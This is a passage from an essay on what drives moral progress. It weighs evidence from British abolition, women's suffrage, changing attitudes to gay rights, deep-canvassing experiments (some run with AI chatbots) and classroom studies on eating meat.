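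The sugar boycott fits this explanation very well. In 1791 the pamphleteer William Fox calculated that a family using five pounds of sugar a week could prevent the enslavement or murder of one person by giving it up for twenty-one months. His arithmetic was shaky, but it let a household estimate its own part in a vast and distant evil. Europeans had been used to seeing the colonies as "beyond the line", where ordinary moral standards did not apply, and Fox connected what happened there to what families ate at home. The prominence of Quakers in the abolition movement also fits, since many of them were merchants and bankers with a reputation for keeping their word.

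The Dutch are the usual objection to Haskell's argument. They had some of the most sophisticated markets in Europe well before the British did, but they never produced a mass movement against slavery. They gave up their slave trade in 1814 under British pressure and kept slavery in Suriname until 1863. Merchants also ran the slave trade, and those in Liverpool were already used to thinking about remote consequences. Haskell could reasonably answer that markets made humanitarian feeling possible without making it certain, but then something else has to explain why it appeared in London and not in Amsterdam.

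Haskell gives reasoning and empathy a larger role than Brown or Williams does. His theory explains why people who had always been able to sympathise with a slave might begin to feel that the slave's suffering was their business. It would also explain why people stepped onto Singer's escalator in a particular period, which Singer never quite did. But that period is the whole rise of commercial society, which took several centuries, so the theory can't explain much about 1787.

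### Revolts in Haiti and Jamaica

The revolt in Saint-Domingue, which began in August 1791 and ended in 1804 with the founding of Haiti, destroyed the richest slave colony in the Americas. Britain tried to seize the colony in 1793 and lost thousands of soldiers there, most of them to yellow fever. Abolitionists blamed the revolt on the importing of desperate captives, while their opponents blamed it on talk of abolition. In the 1790s more people seem to have believed the opponents.

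The revolt may have helped indirectly, by removing Britain's main competitor in sugar and so making abolition look less risky. It did not deter buyers of enslaved people. History Reclaimed, a site run by historians who defend Britain's record, notes that the number of Africans transported and their price both kept rising after 1791.

The Jamaican revolt of 1831–32 is more likely to have influenced Parliament. Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist preacher, organised what began as a strike over Christmas, and it spread through the north-west of the island. The authorities executed more than 300 people and hanged Sharpe on 23 May 1832. A week later, according to Understanding Slavery's *Bussa and Christmas Rebellions*, Parliament appointed a committee to consider how to end slavery. Planters had also burned down mission chapels, and missionaries came home and told British congregations about it.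 Many churchgoers had never met a slave but could easily imagine themselves as persecuted Baptists.

Leon-Ablan (2024), in *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire*, tries to measure how slave revolts affected parliamentary votes on abolition. The final bill passed its second reading unopposed, so he used seven earlier votes on compensation and apprenticeship from June and July 1833. For each of 192 English and Welsh boroughs, he counted the residents who owned slaves in colonies where a large revolt had occurred since 1823. Boroughs with more such owners were more likely to have an MP who voted with the abolitionists. He estimates that the revolts accounted for between 37 and 43 votes.

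The pattern held within Jamaica when he compared owners with slaves in the four rebel parishes to owners with slaves elsewhere on the island. He argues that revolts made slaves a worse investment. Prices at forced sales in Jamaica fell sharply after a rising in the winter of 1823–24. An owner in Bath whose property might be burned in a revolt had good reason to prefer cash from the government.

This work is clever, but the abolitionist side in these votes wanted to pay owners less and free the apprentices sooner, so owners hoping for a generous settlement should have pressed their members to vote the other way. The price series also stops in 1827, before the Jamaican revolt. Most members who voted with the abolitionists had made no promise to do so, but 60 per cent of those who had publicly pledged to support abolition before the election voted that way, compared with 26 per cent of those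 who had not. Public commitments, or the convictions behind them, evidently mattered too.

If Leon-Ablan is right, some of the decisive votes in 1833 came from owners who were getting rid of a bad asset, and moral development played no part in them. Still, many earlier revolts had lowered the price of slaves without putting emancipation before Parliament. Debates in London also influenced the revolts. Before the Demerara revolt of 1823, a rumour spread among the enslaved that the king had freed them and the planters were hiding it. The debates gave enslaved people hope, and the revolts that followed changed the debates. This is contention of the sort Anderson describes, though the owners may have learned more about risk than about justice.

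### Coal, water mills and petitions

*Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, National Bureau of Economic Research, 2023) is the most detailed attempt to connect abolition with economic change. Figueroa and Fouka collected 12,124 antislavery petitions sent to the House of Commons between 1788 and 1833 and matched them to some 9,000 parishes in England and Wales. They then tested whether parishes sent more petitions as they industrialized.

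Figueroa and Fouka used two features of a parish that nobody could have arranged for the sake of abolition: how much of it lay over coal, and how many water mills it had in the fifteenth century. Places with old mills had the water power and the mechanics that early factories needed. As Britain burned more coal and made more goods, parishes with these advantages should have industrialised faster than the rest. Figueroa and Fouka took this approach because yearly figures for local industry do not exist, and because simply comparing Manchester with a farming village would not answer the question, since the two differed in wealth, religion and much else.

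They then compared each parish with itself over time, which removes the influence of any parish characteristics that stayed the same. They also removed the effects of nationwide events in a given year, such as a national petition drive. In further checks, they accounted for each parish's distance from London and the ports, its connection to markets, and the number of Quaker meeting houses.

Over the period, petitions rose by about 19 per cent more in parishes with the most coal than in those with none, and by 21 per cent more in parishes with the most mills than in those with none. If a group of parishes without coal sent 100 petitions, a similar group on a coalfield might have sent about 119. The difference is real, but most of the petitions would have been sent even without the coal.

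Medieval millers built where plenty of water ran down a steep slope, so Figueroa and Fouka also used water flow and slope to predict where the mills would be. This should avoid the problem that places with mills may already have been unusual in some other way. The estimated effect was about twenty times as large as before. They suggest this is because the old mill records are patchy and the test picks out the places where water power mattered most. Both explanations may be true, but when two estimates differ this much, it is safer to trust the direction of the effect than its size.

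Industrial parishes also petitioned more for parliamentary reform and for the rights of Catholics and Dissenters. They did not petition more in defence of slavery, so the result doesn't merely reflect the growing popularity of petitions.

#### Who signed and who voted

Parish totals don't show whether mill owners or mill hands were behind the petitions. Most of the originals burned with the Palace of Westminster in 1834, but one from Manchester in 1806 survives, with 2,348 names. Family historians have found occupations for 281 of them in trade directories. Manufacturers were the largest group, with 43, followed by textile workers, with 42. Manufacturers also tended to sign early. On average, their names appear on the third of the nine sheets, compared with the fifth for others with a known occupation.

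Figueroa and Fouka conclude that industrialists led the campaign for abolition. I expect the directories exaggerate industrialists' role, though, since they listed people who had businesses to advertise.

 The other 2,000 or so signers, who left no trace in them, were probably humbler people.

Two other sources support a leading role for manufacturers. Among 3,463 men prominent enough to have an entry in the *Oxford Dictionary of National Biography*, the best predictor of joining the abolition society in 1787 was being a Quaker, followed by a background in manufacturing. In the Parliament of 1833, industrialists were 36 percentage points more likely than other members to vote at least once with the antislavery side, or 27 points after allowing for party, religion, education and constituency. Members who owned slaves were 21 points less likely. However, only 25 of the 546 members were industrialists,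 so they could not have carried the bill alone.

Economic interest explains part of this, since only one of the 25 industrialists had any link to slave ownership, compared with 30 per cent of the merchants. But few aristocratic members had such links either, and they tended to oppose abolition. Figueroa and Fouka think values account for the difference. They counted universal and communal words in speeches, much as Jetter did in books, and found that industrialists favoured universal words even in debates unrelated to slavery. This is the weakest part of the study, because the difference was tiny and became statistically uncertain when they compared speeches within the same debate. "Justice" and "injustice" were also among the words industrialists used relatively little.

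The study suggests how a society could change its morals without many people changing their minds. In a hypothetical county, ten landowners tolerate slavery and ten manufacturers condemn it. If the manufacturers become three times as rich, they can pay for pamphlets, hire halls and get themselves elected. Neighbours who already disliked slavery then become more willing to say so, because joining a large movement is easier than starting one. The county turns against slavery even though none of the twenty men has changed his mind.

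Reasoning and empathy might still explain why the manufacturers condemned slavery, a question Figueroa and Fouka say they have no answer to. Their method also cannot explain why petitions surged in 1788 or 1833, because it is designed to exclude anything that affected the whole country at once.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Brown told 80,000 Hours that the abolition of the slave trade and slavery was "very unlikely", given how profitable both were. He thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century. Slavery would not have become a political issue in the same way without the American Revolution, and other countries would have felt little pressure to follow Britain if it had not used its navy and diplomats. The philosopher William MacAskill built on this in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which describes the late eighteenth century as a time when values could have settled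 in more than one way.

The growth of slavery in the United States is strong evidence against the common argument that industry would have made slavery obsolete. Lancashire's mills, which enriched Manchester's abolitionists, needed cotton, and their demand made slaves in Mississippi more valuable. The number of people enslaved in the United States grew from about 900,000 in 1800 to nearly 4 million in 1860.

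A better reply is that some places acted against slavery before Britain did. Vermont banned adult slavery in 1777, Pennsylvania began gradual emancipation in 1780, and Massachusetts courts had effectively ended slavery by 1783. Brown accepts that Massachusetts might have acted even without American independence. Haiti is harder to reconcile with his claim that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force, because the people of Saint-Domingue freed themselves while British troops were trying to put them back to work.

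The third reply, which would appeal to Singer, is that the case against slavery is so strong that somebody would eventually have won with it. Perhaps so, but "eventually" can mean generations. The Germantown Quakers made the case in 1688, and the people then enslaved in the British colonies died as slaves, as did most of their children and grandchildren.

Part of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Brown makes a good case that a British campaign in the 1780s depended on a particular war. It is much harder to show that without it no campaign would have begun by, say, 1850, as industry grew, literacy spread and enslaved people continued to revolt. Brown grants that if Clarkson had died of smallpox at six, there might still have been a movement, though a different one. We cannot test whether a campaign would have begun later, but a delay of even thirty years would have meant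 another generation in slavery.

### An old argument and a new campaign

The psychological accounts work best for people like Clarkson. In 1785 he entered a Latin essay competition at Cambridge on whether it was lawful to enslave people against their will. To win the prize, he read everything he could find about the slave trade, and the evidence distressed him so much that he could hardly sleep. Riding to London afterwards, he got off his horse in Hertfordshire, sat down by the road and concluded that if what he had written was true, somebody ought to put an end to it. He is a very good example of Singer's escalator, because he started reasoning for one purpose and could not stop where he wanted. But horror and ambition drove him as well as logic.

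These accounts also explain what campaigners said. Campaigners asked Britons to compare cases and to imagine the hold of a slave ship, and former slaves wrote narratives that helped readers do both. Clarkson wrote that the plan of the *Brookes* made an "instantaneous impression of horror" on everyone who saw it, a reaction that resembles the empathy Hunt describes. In April 1833 several newspapers printed a letter from the Society of Friends that applied the command to love one's neighbour to people "of every nation, tongue and colour".

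That is nearly what the four men in Germantown had written 145 years before. The argument had hardly changed, so it can't explain why other Quakers put aside the Germantown document but the later petition campaign drew more than a million signatures. It also can't explain why this happened in Britain. French reformers who had read the same philosophers founded an antislavery society in 1788, with Condorcet among its leaders, but it remained a small club of well-connected people.

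Theories that explain abolition by changes in how people thought have the most trouble explaining how opinion became law. Figueroa and Fouka found that the number of petitions from a constituency did not predict how its member voted in 1833. Petitions may have influenced Parliament as a whole by making slavery impossible to ignore, but the act also needed a reformed House of Commons, frightened investors and £20 million, all of which went to slave owners. King's Collections' *Emancipation* credits a combination of public opinion, the Jamaican revolt and the election that followed the 1832 Reform Act. Wilberforce, who was dying, thanked God that he had lived to see England willing to give the £20 million to abolish slavery.

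## What later rights campaigns show

Later rights campaigns left election returns, decades of opinion surveys and a few randomised experiments. There were no opinion polls on slavery in Britain in 1788, and no experiments on the people who signed the petitions. If reasoning or empathy drives moral progress, it should therefore be easier to see in the later records.

### Votes for women: New Zealand in 1893, Switzerland in 1971

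In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), John Stuart Mill argued that societies which no longer fixed people's rank by birth had no good reason to fix it by sex. This is an appeal to consistency of the kind Singer describes. Editions came out in Australia and New Zealand within the year, along with French, German, Swedish and Danish translations. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, but Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971. Mill's argument was available to readers in both countries, so it does not explain the 78-year gap.

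In 1893, Kate Sheppard and her fellow campaigners in New Zealand, many of them from the temperance movement, collected nearly 32,000 signatures for women's suffrage, from almost a quarter of the colony's adult women of European descent. The petition made the question hard to avoid, but the suffrage bill passed the upper house by 20 votes to 18 because two opposition members who had been against women's suffrage voted for it. They were annoyed that the premier, Richard Seddon, who wanted the bill to fail, had pressed another member to change his vote.

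In *Forging the Franchise* (2018), a comparison of Britain, France and the United States, the political scientist Dawn Teele argues that politicians extended the vote to women when they faced close competition and expected women to support them, and that a large, organised movement made this expectation more credible. In France, by contrast, the lower house voted for women's suffrage several times between the wars, but the Senate blocked it, partly because the anticlerical Radicals feared that Catholic women would vote for the right. Frenchwomen gained the vote only in 1944.

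Beliefs about women probably mattered too. The sociologist Holly McCammon and her colleagues found in 2001 that American states were more likely to adopt women's suffrage as more women entered higher education and the professions. They think this changed what male politicians believed women could do. Buchanan and Powell similarly argue that people must have a chance to display an ability before others will credit them with it.

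In Switzerland, existing voters had to decide whether to give women the vote, because changing the constitution required a referendum in which only men could vote. Support among those voting rose from 33 per cent in 1959 to 66 per cent in 1971. Younger voters replace older ones too slowly to explain this rise. Perhaps a quarter of an electorate turns over in twelve years, so even if every man who died had voted no and every new voter said yes, support would have reached only about 58 per cent. Turnout was lower in 1971, which makes the comparison less exact, but many men must have changed their minds.

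In between, several cantons had let women vote in their own elections, starting with Vaud and Neuchâtel in 1959, and men elsewhere could see that nothing terrible followed. Then in 1968 the government proposed to sign the European Convention on Human Rights with an exemption that would let it keep denying women the vote. Thousands of people protested in Bern the following March. The cantons' experience fits Anderson's idea of experiments in living, and Switzerland's embarrassment, as a democracy, in front of its neighbours fits Appiah's account of honour.

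The theories of Hunt, Pinker and Kohlberg don't easily explain why Swiss men rejected women's suffrage in 1959. These men could read, had been to school and lived in one of the world's oldest democracies. They also lived with women, so they had plenty of contact with them and affection for them. Perhaps reasoning did persuade many of them during the 1960s, but then something else must explain why this took so much longer than in New Zealand.

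Teele's explanation applies only partly to abolition. Politicians who enfranchised women could hope for their votes, but the members of Parliament who voted to abolish slavery in 1833 did not expect votes from the people they freed. The Swiss case is more relevant because it shows how much a reform depends on whose consent it needs. Parliament could overrule the West Indian planters, but slaveholders controlled the state governments in the American South, where slavery ended only after a war.

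### Gay rights: how many people changed their minds

In the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American opinion, about seven in ten respondents in 1973 said that sex between adults of the same sex was always wrong. That share rose to about three-quarters in the late 1980s and fell to about a third by 2018. Support for same-sex marriage rose from roughly 12 per cent in 1988 to 68 per cent in 2018.

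The hardening of opinion in the 1980s coincided with the AIDS epidemic, which fits Buchanan and Powell's theory about threat. But religious conservatives were also gaining political influence in those years, and the survey cannot separate the effects of the two.

Some of the later change in attitudes came from tolerant young people replacing less tolerant old ones. Using survey answers about same-sex marriage from 1988 to 2006, the sociologist Dawn Baunach (2011) estimated that about two-thirds of the change came from people revising their views and one-third from generational replacement. An account of what happens in individual minds therefore has a large share of the change to explain. No comparable estimate exists for abolition.

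In 2013 the Pew Research Center asked Americans who had come to support same-sex marriage why they had changed their minds. About a third said they knew someone gay, and a quarter said they had thought about it more or had grown older and more open. If two-thirds of the overall change in opinion came from such converts, and a quarter of them reasoned their way to their new view, reasoning would account for about a sixth of the change. That is more than the 10 per cent that Rehren and Blunden thought might make reasoning an important cause. But the quarter includes people who had just grown older, and Haidt's work suggests that people are poor judges of why they changed their minds.

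The most common survey answer supports Kumar and Campbell's account of people with gay friends and relatives. May adds that activism alone doesn't explain the speed of the change well, because every social movement has activists. But the survey answers don't show whether a mother who accepted her son had noticed an inconsistency or just loved him more than she disliked homosexuality.

More recent polls suggest that some people may not hold their new views firmly. Gallup found that support for same-sex marriage fell slightly, from 71 per cent in 2023 to 68 per cent in 2025, but among Republicans it fell from 55 per cent in 2022 to 41 per cent in 2025. If Kumar and Campbell are right that reasoned beliefs last, many of the Republicans who stopped supporting same-sex marriage had probably come to support it in some other way, such as by following their party.

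The mechanism does not apply well to Georgian Britain, because a family in Manchester could not have found out that one of its sons was an enslaved African.

### Ten minutes on the doorstep

Experiments can show what caused the changes in opinion that surveys record. The best-known doorstep experiment on same-sex marriage cannot be used as evidence, because the journal *Science* retracted it in 2015 after the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, with a colleague, reported irregularities in its data. Their own experiments concern transgender people and unauthorised immigrants.

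In *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016), 56 canvassers in Miami visited voters who had earlier filled in what looked like an unrelated survey. They talked with a randomly chosen group about transgender people and with the rest about recycling. In the conversations about transgender people, which lasted about ten minutes, canvassers asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different and to consider whether a transgender person's experience might be similar. Of the voters approached, 501 came to the door, and most answered follow-up surveys for three months.

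People who had talked about transgender people rated them about 10 points more warmly on a 100-point scale than those who had not, and the effect was still there three months later. By comparison, Americans' ratings of gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points in the fourteen years after 1998. An advertisement attacking a law against discrimination reduced support for the law in both groups, but the gap between them remained and the advertisement's effect soon faded.

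This conversation combined stories, arguments, information and sympathetic listening, any of which could have produced the effect. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) separated the arguments and information from the stories and listening. Before the 2018 elections, canvassers in Tennessee and California reached 2,374 voters. One group heard arguments for more generous treatment of unauthorised immigrants and corrections of common misconceptions. With a second group, canvassers added stories about immigrants they knew, asked voters about a time when someone had shown them compassion, and listened without judging. A third group had a short conversation about another topic.

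The arguments alone had no detectable effect. With the stories added, attitudes improved by 0.08 standard deviations, and most of the improvement lasted for at least four months. If attitudes follow a bell curve, that would move the average voter from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The share of pro-immigrant policies that voters strongly supported rose from 29 to 33 per cent. Two further experiments returned to transgender people, with these results:

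| Experiment | Conversation | Effect in standard deviations | Last follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami, transgender people | Stories and arguments | 0.16 | 3 months |
| Immigrants | Stories and arguments | 0.08 | 3–6 months |
| Immigrants | Arguments only | 0.02 (not detectable) | 3–6 months |
| Four cities, transgender people | Personal stories, a video and arguments | 0.08 | 1 month |
| Four cities, transgender people | A video story and arguments | 0.08 | 1 month |
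| Four cities, by telephone | Personal stories and arguments | 0.04 | 1 month |

The figures include people who opened the door and then declined to talk, so the effect on those who stayed was somewhat larger. No group heard stories without arguments, so the experiment didn't test the effect of stories alone. The version with stories also took 11 minutes on average instead of 5, which could explain part of the difference, although a longer conversation was no more effective in the four-city experiment.

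Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, found that conversations in which voters heard about an outsider's experience worked just as well when the voters were not asked to compare it with their own. Asking for that comparison is close to the consistency reasoning Marius used when he asked his mother to imagine him as the fugitive. Hunt's theory predicts the finding better than Kumar and Campbell's. Equiano's readers also began by hearing what had happened to him, whether or not they then compared it with their own lives.

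#### Newer replications

Attempts to repeat these results on other subjects, or with a chatbot instead of a canvasser, have mostly found effects in the same direction. In *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?*, a field experiment published in 2025, conversations about reducing the number of people in jail increased support for that goal when measured a week later. The effect held up poorly after people saw an opposing message, and after six months.

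Costello, Pennycook and colleagues, in *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, had 1,108 Americans talk to an AI system about either immigration or smartphones. Prejudice fell by 0.12 standard deviations, and a reduction was still detectable five weeks later, during the 2024 election. Attitudes changed most when the AI told a particular immigrant's story to someone who had no such experience to draw on. Exchanging information alone did not predict change. Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, tested whether a chatbot could reduce prejudice against transgender people. They found a positive effect after statistical adjustment, but participants dropped out of the two groups at different rates, so the true effect could be zero.

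The evidence against factual argument is less uniform. In *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees*, Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of chatbot conversation with neutral small talk. Among 554 people in Britain, playing the part of a refugee raised willingness to support refugees by 9.7 points out of 100, while correcting misconceptions raised it by a negligible 1.1. Among 250 people in Kenya, role-play raised it by 12.6 points and corrections by 6.9. The Kenyans had met refugees much more often, so facts may be more persuasive to people who can connect them with someone they know. However, the Kenyan sample was small and young, and in a separate British experiment the effects were weaker two weeks later.

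Participants became more willing to help refugees, but none of the conversations in either country detectably changed their general perceptions of refugees, such as how threatening they seemed. In Kumar and Campbell's theory, more accurate beliefs about a group should come first.

Together, the experiments favour explanations based on feeling over those based on argument, at least for ten-minute conversations between strangers. Abolitionists had decades to make their case, so their arguments could persuade people in ways that are impossible in a short doorstep conversation. The experiments also depended on political organisations, which chose the subject, trained the canvassers and sent them out. Even when a story changes a voter's mind, a movement is usually needed to organise people to tell it.

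### Animals: Singer tests his own argument

Singer makes his argument most explicitly in the case of animals. In *Animal Liberation* (1975), he argued that if like interests deserve equal weight, the pleasure of eating meat cannot justify what factory farms do to animals. Many readers say the book made them vegetarians, and Singer helped study whether such arguments change what people buy.

Singer and Bradford Cokelet thought that students who studied the ethics of eating meat would buy less of it, but Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference, based on his earlier findings about ethics professors. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) tested this in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* with 1,332 students from four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. Some students read an article against eating meat, discussed it for fifty minutes and could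 watch a video with footage from factory farms. The others had the same kind of lesson on charitable giving.

The researchers then obtained 13,642 receipts for food that 495 of the students had bought on campus. Before the class, 52 per cent of purchases of at least $4.99 (about the price of a cheeseburger) contained meat in both groups. Afterwards the figure was 45 per cent among students who had discussed meat and still 52 per cent among the rest. The reduction lasted at least several weeks. About 43 per cent of the students who had discussed meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the others.

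The receipts showed only one clear convert to vegetarianism, while many students cut back a little on meat. Thinking factory-farmed meat unethical was only weakly correlated with buying meat (−0.13, or less than 2 per cent of the variation). If the argument had changed behaviour mainly by changing beliefs, the correlation should have been stronger.

The experiment had other weaknesses. Students' assignment to topics was close to random only in the spring term, and all the teaching assistants who led the discussions of meat were vegetarians. When the researchers gave students vouchers for a campus restaurant, 10 per cent of each group chose a meal without meat, though too few students used the vouchers to show much. The students in the charity group had read Singer's article against spending money on luxuries, yet they were less inclined than the others to say they would avoid such spending.

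Schwitzgebel told Scientific American that he suspected social influence had mattered most and rational argument least, while his co-authors gave reasoning more credit. The psychologist Nina Strohminger doubted that the change would last.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) tested some of these suspicions in a second study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*. They showed the video to only half of 730 students and used mostly non-vegetarian teaching assistants. Meat fell from 30 to 23 per cent of all purchases, but stayed level among 226 students who had not taken the courses. It fell about as much under non-vegetarian assistants as under vegetarian ones, so students were not simply copying their teachers.

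The video made no detectable difference to students' opinions, but it may have affected what they bought. Meat fell from 30 to 21 per cent of purchases among those who saw it and from 30 to 25 per cent among those who only read and talked. The second drop was barely statistically significant, and the receipts came from just 113 students. That drop is still some of the best evidence that an argument, without upsetting pictures, can change what people do. Pity could also explain it, as could the influence of classmates, who talked about meat in every group.

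How long such changes last is uncertain. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe an experiment by the economist Andrew Jalil and others, in which students heard about the effects of meat on the climate and on health. The share of their meals containing meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent, then gradually returned to roughly its old level within the academic year. But in a longer follow-up published in 2023, Jalil's team reported that these students had bought less meat than the control group for three years.

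#### Meanwhile, the world eats more meat

World meat production rose from roughly 115 million tonnes when *Animal Liberation* appeared to more than 360 million tonnes by 2023, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Population growth explains only part of the increase. Production per person also rose, from about 28 to about 45 kilograms a year, mainly because people in countries such as China and Brazil could afford more meat.

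Schwitzgebel and colleagues calculate that if everyone in the United States ate 3 per cent less meat, farmers would raise and kill 256 million fewer land animals a year. That is about 0.3 per cent of the more than 80 billion that people slaughter worldwide each year. The classroom result is compatible with the world figures, because an argument can reduce meat-eating among those who study it while rising incomes increase it among everyone else.

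The comparison is still awkward for Singer's theory. Animals cannot vote, petition or organise, so the argument for animals gets less help from the forces that Anderson and Teele describe than it does in any human case. Meat consumption has kept rising despite half a century of argument, a famous book and many capable defenders. This is partly because nearly everyone would have to change their daily habits to give up meat, whereas accepting a neighbour's marriage takes very little effort.

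What people buy may also be the wrong measure. In 2018 about 63 per cent of Californian voters approved a ban on selling eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very small enclosures, although most of them had presumably been buying such products. Britain likewise abolished slavery even though most people had kept using sugar during the sugar boycott. People could sign a petition against slavery without giving up sugar.
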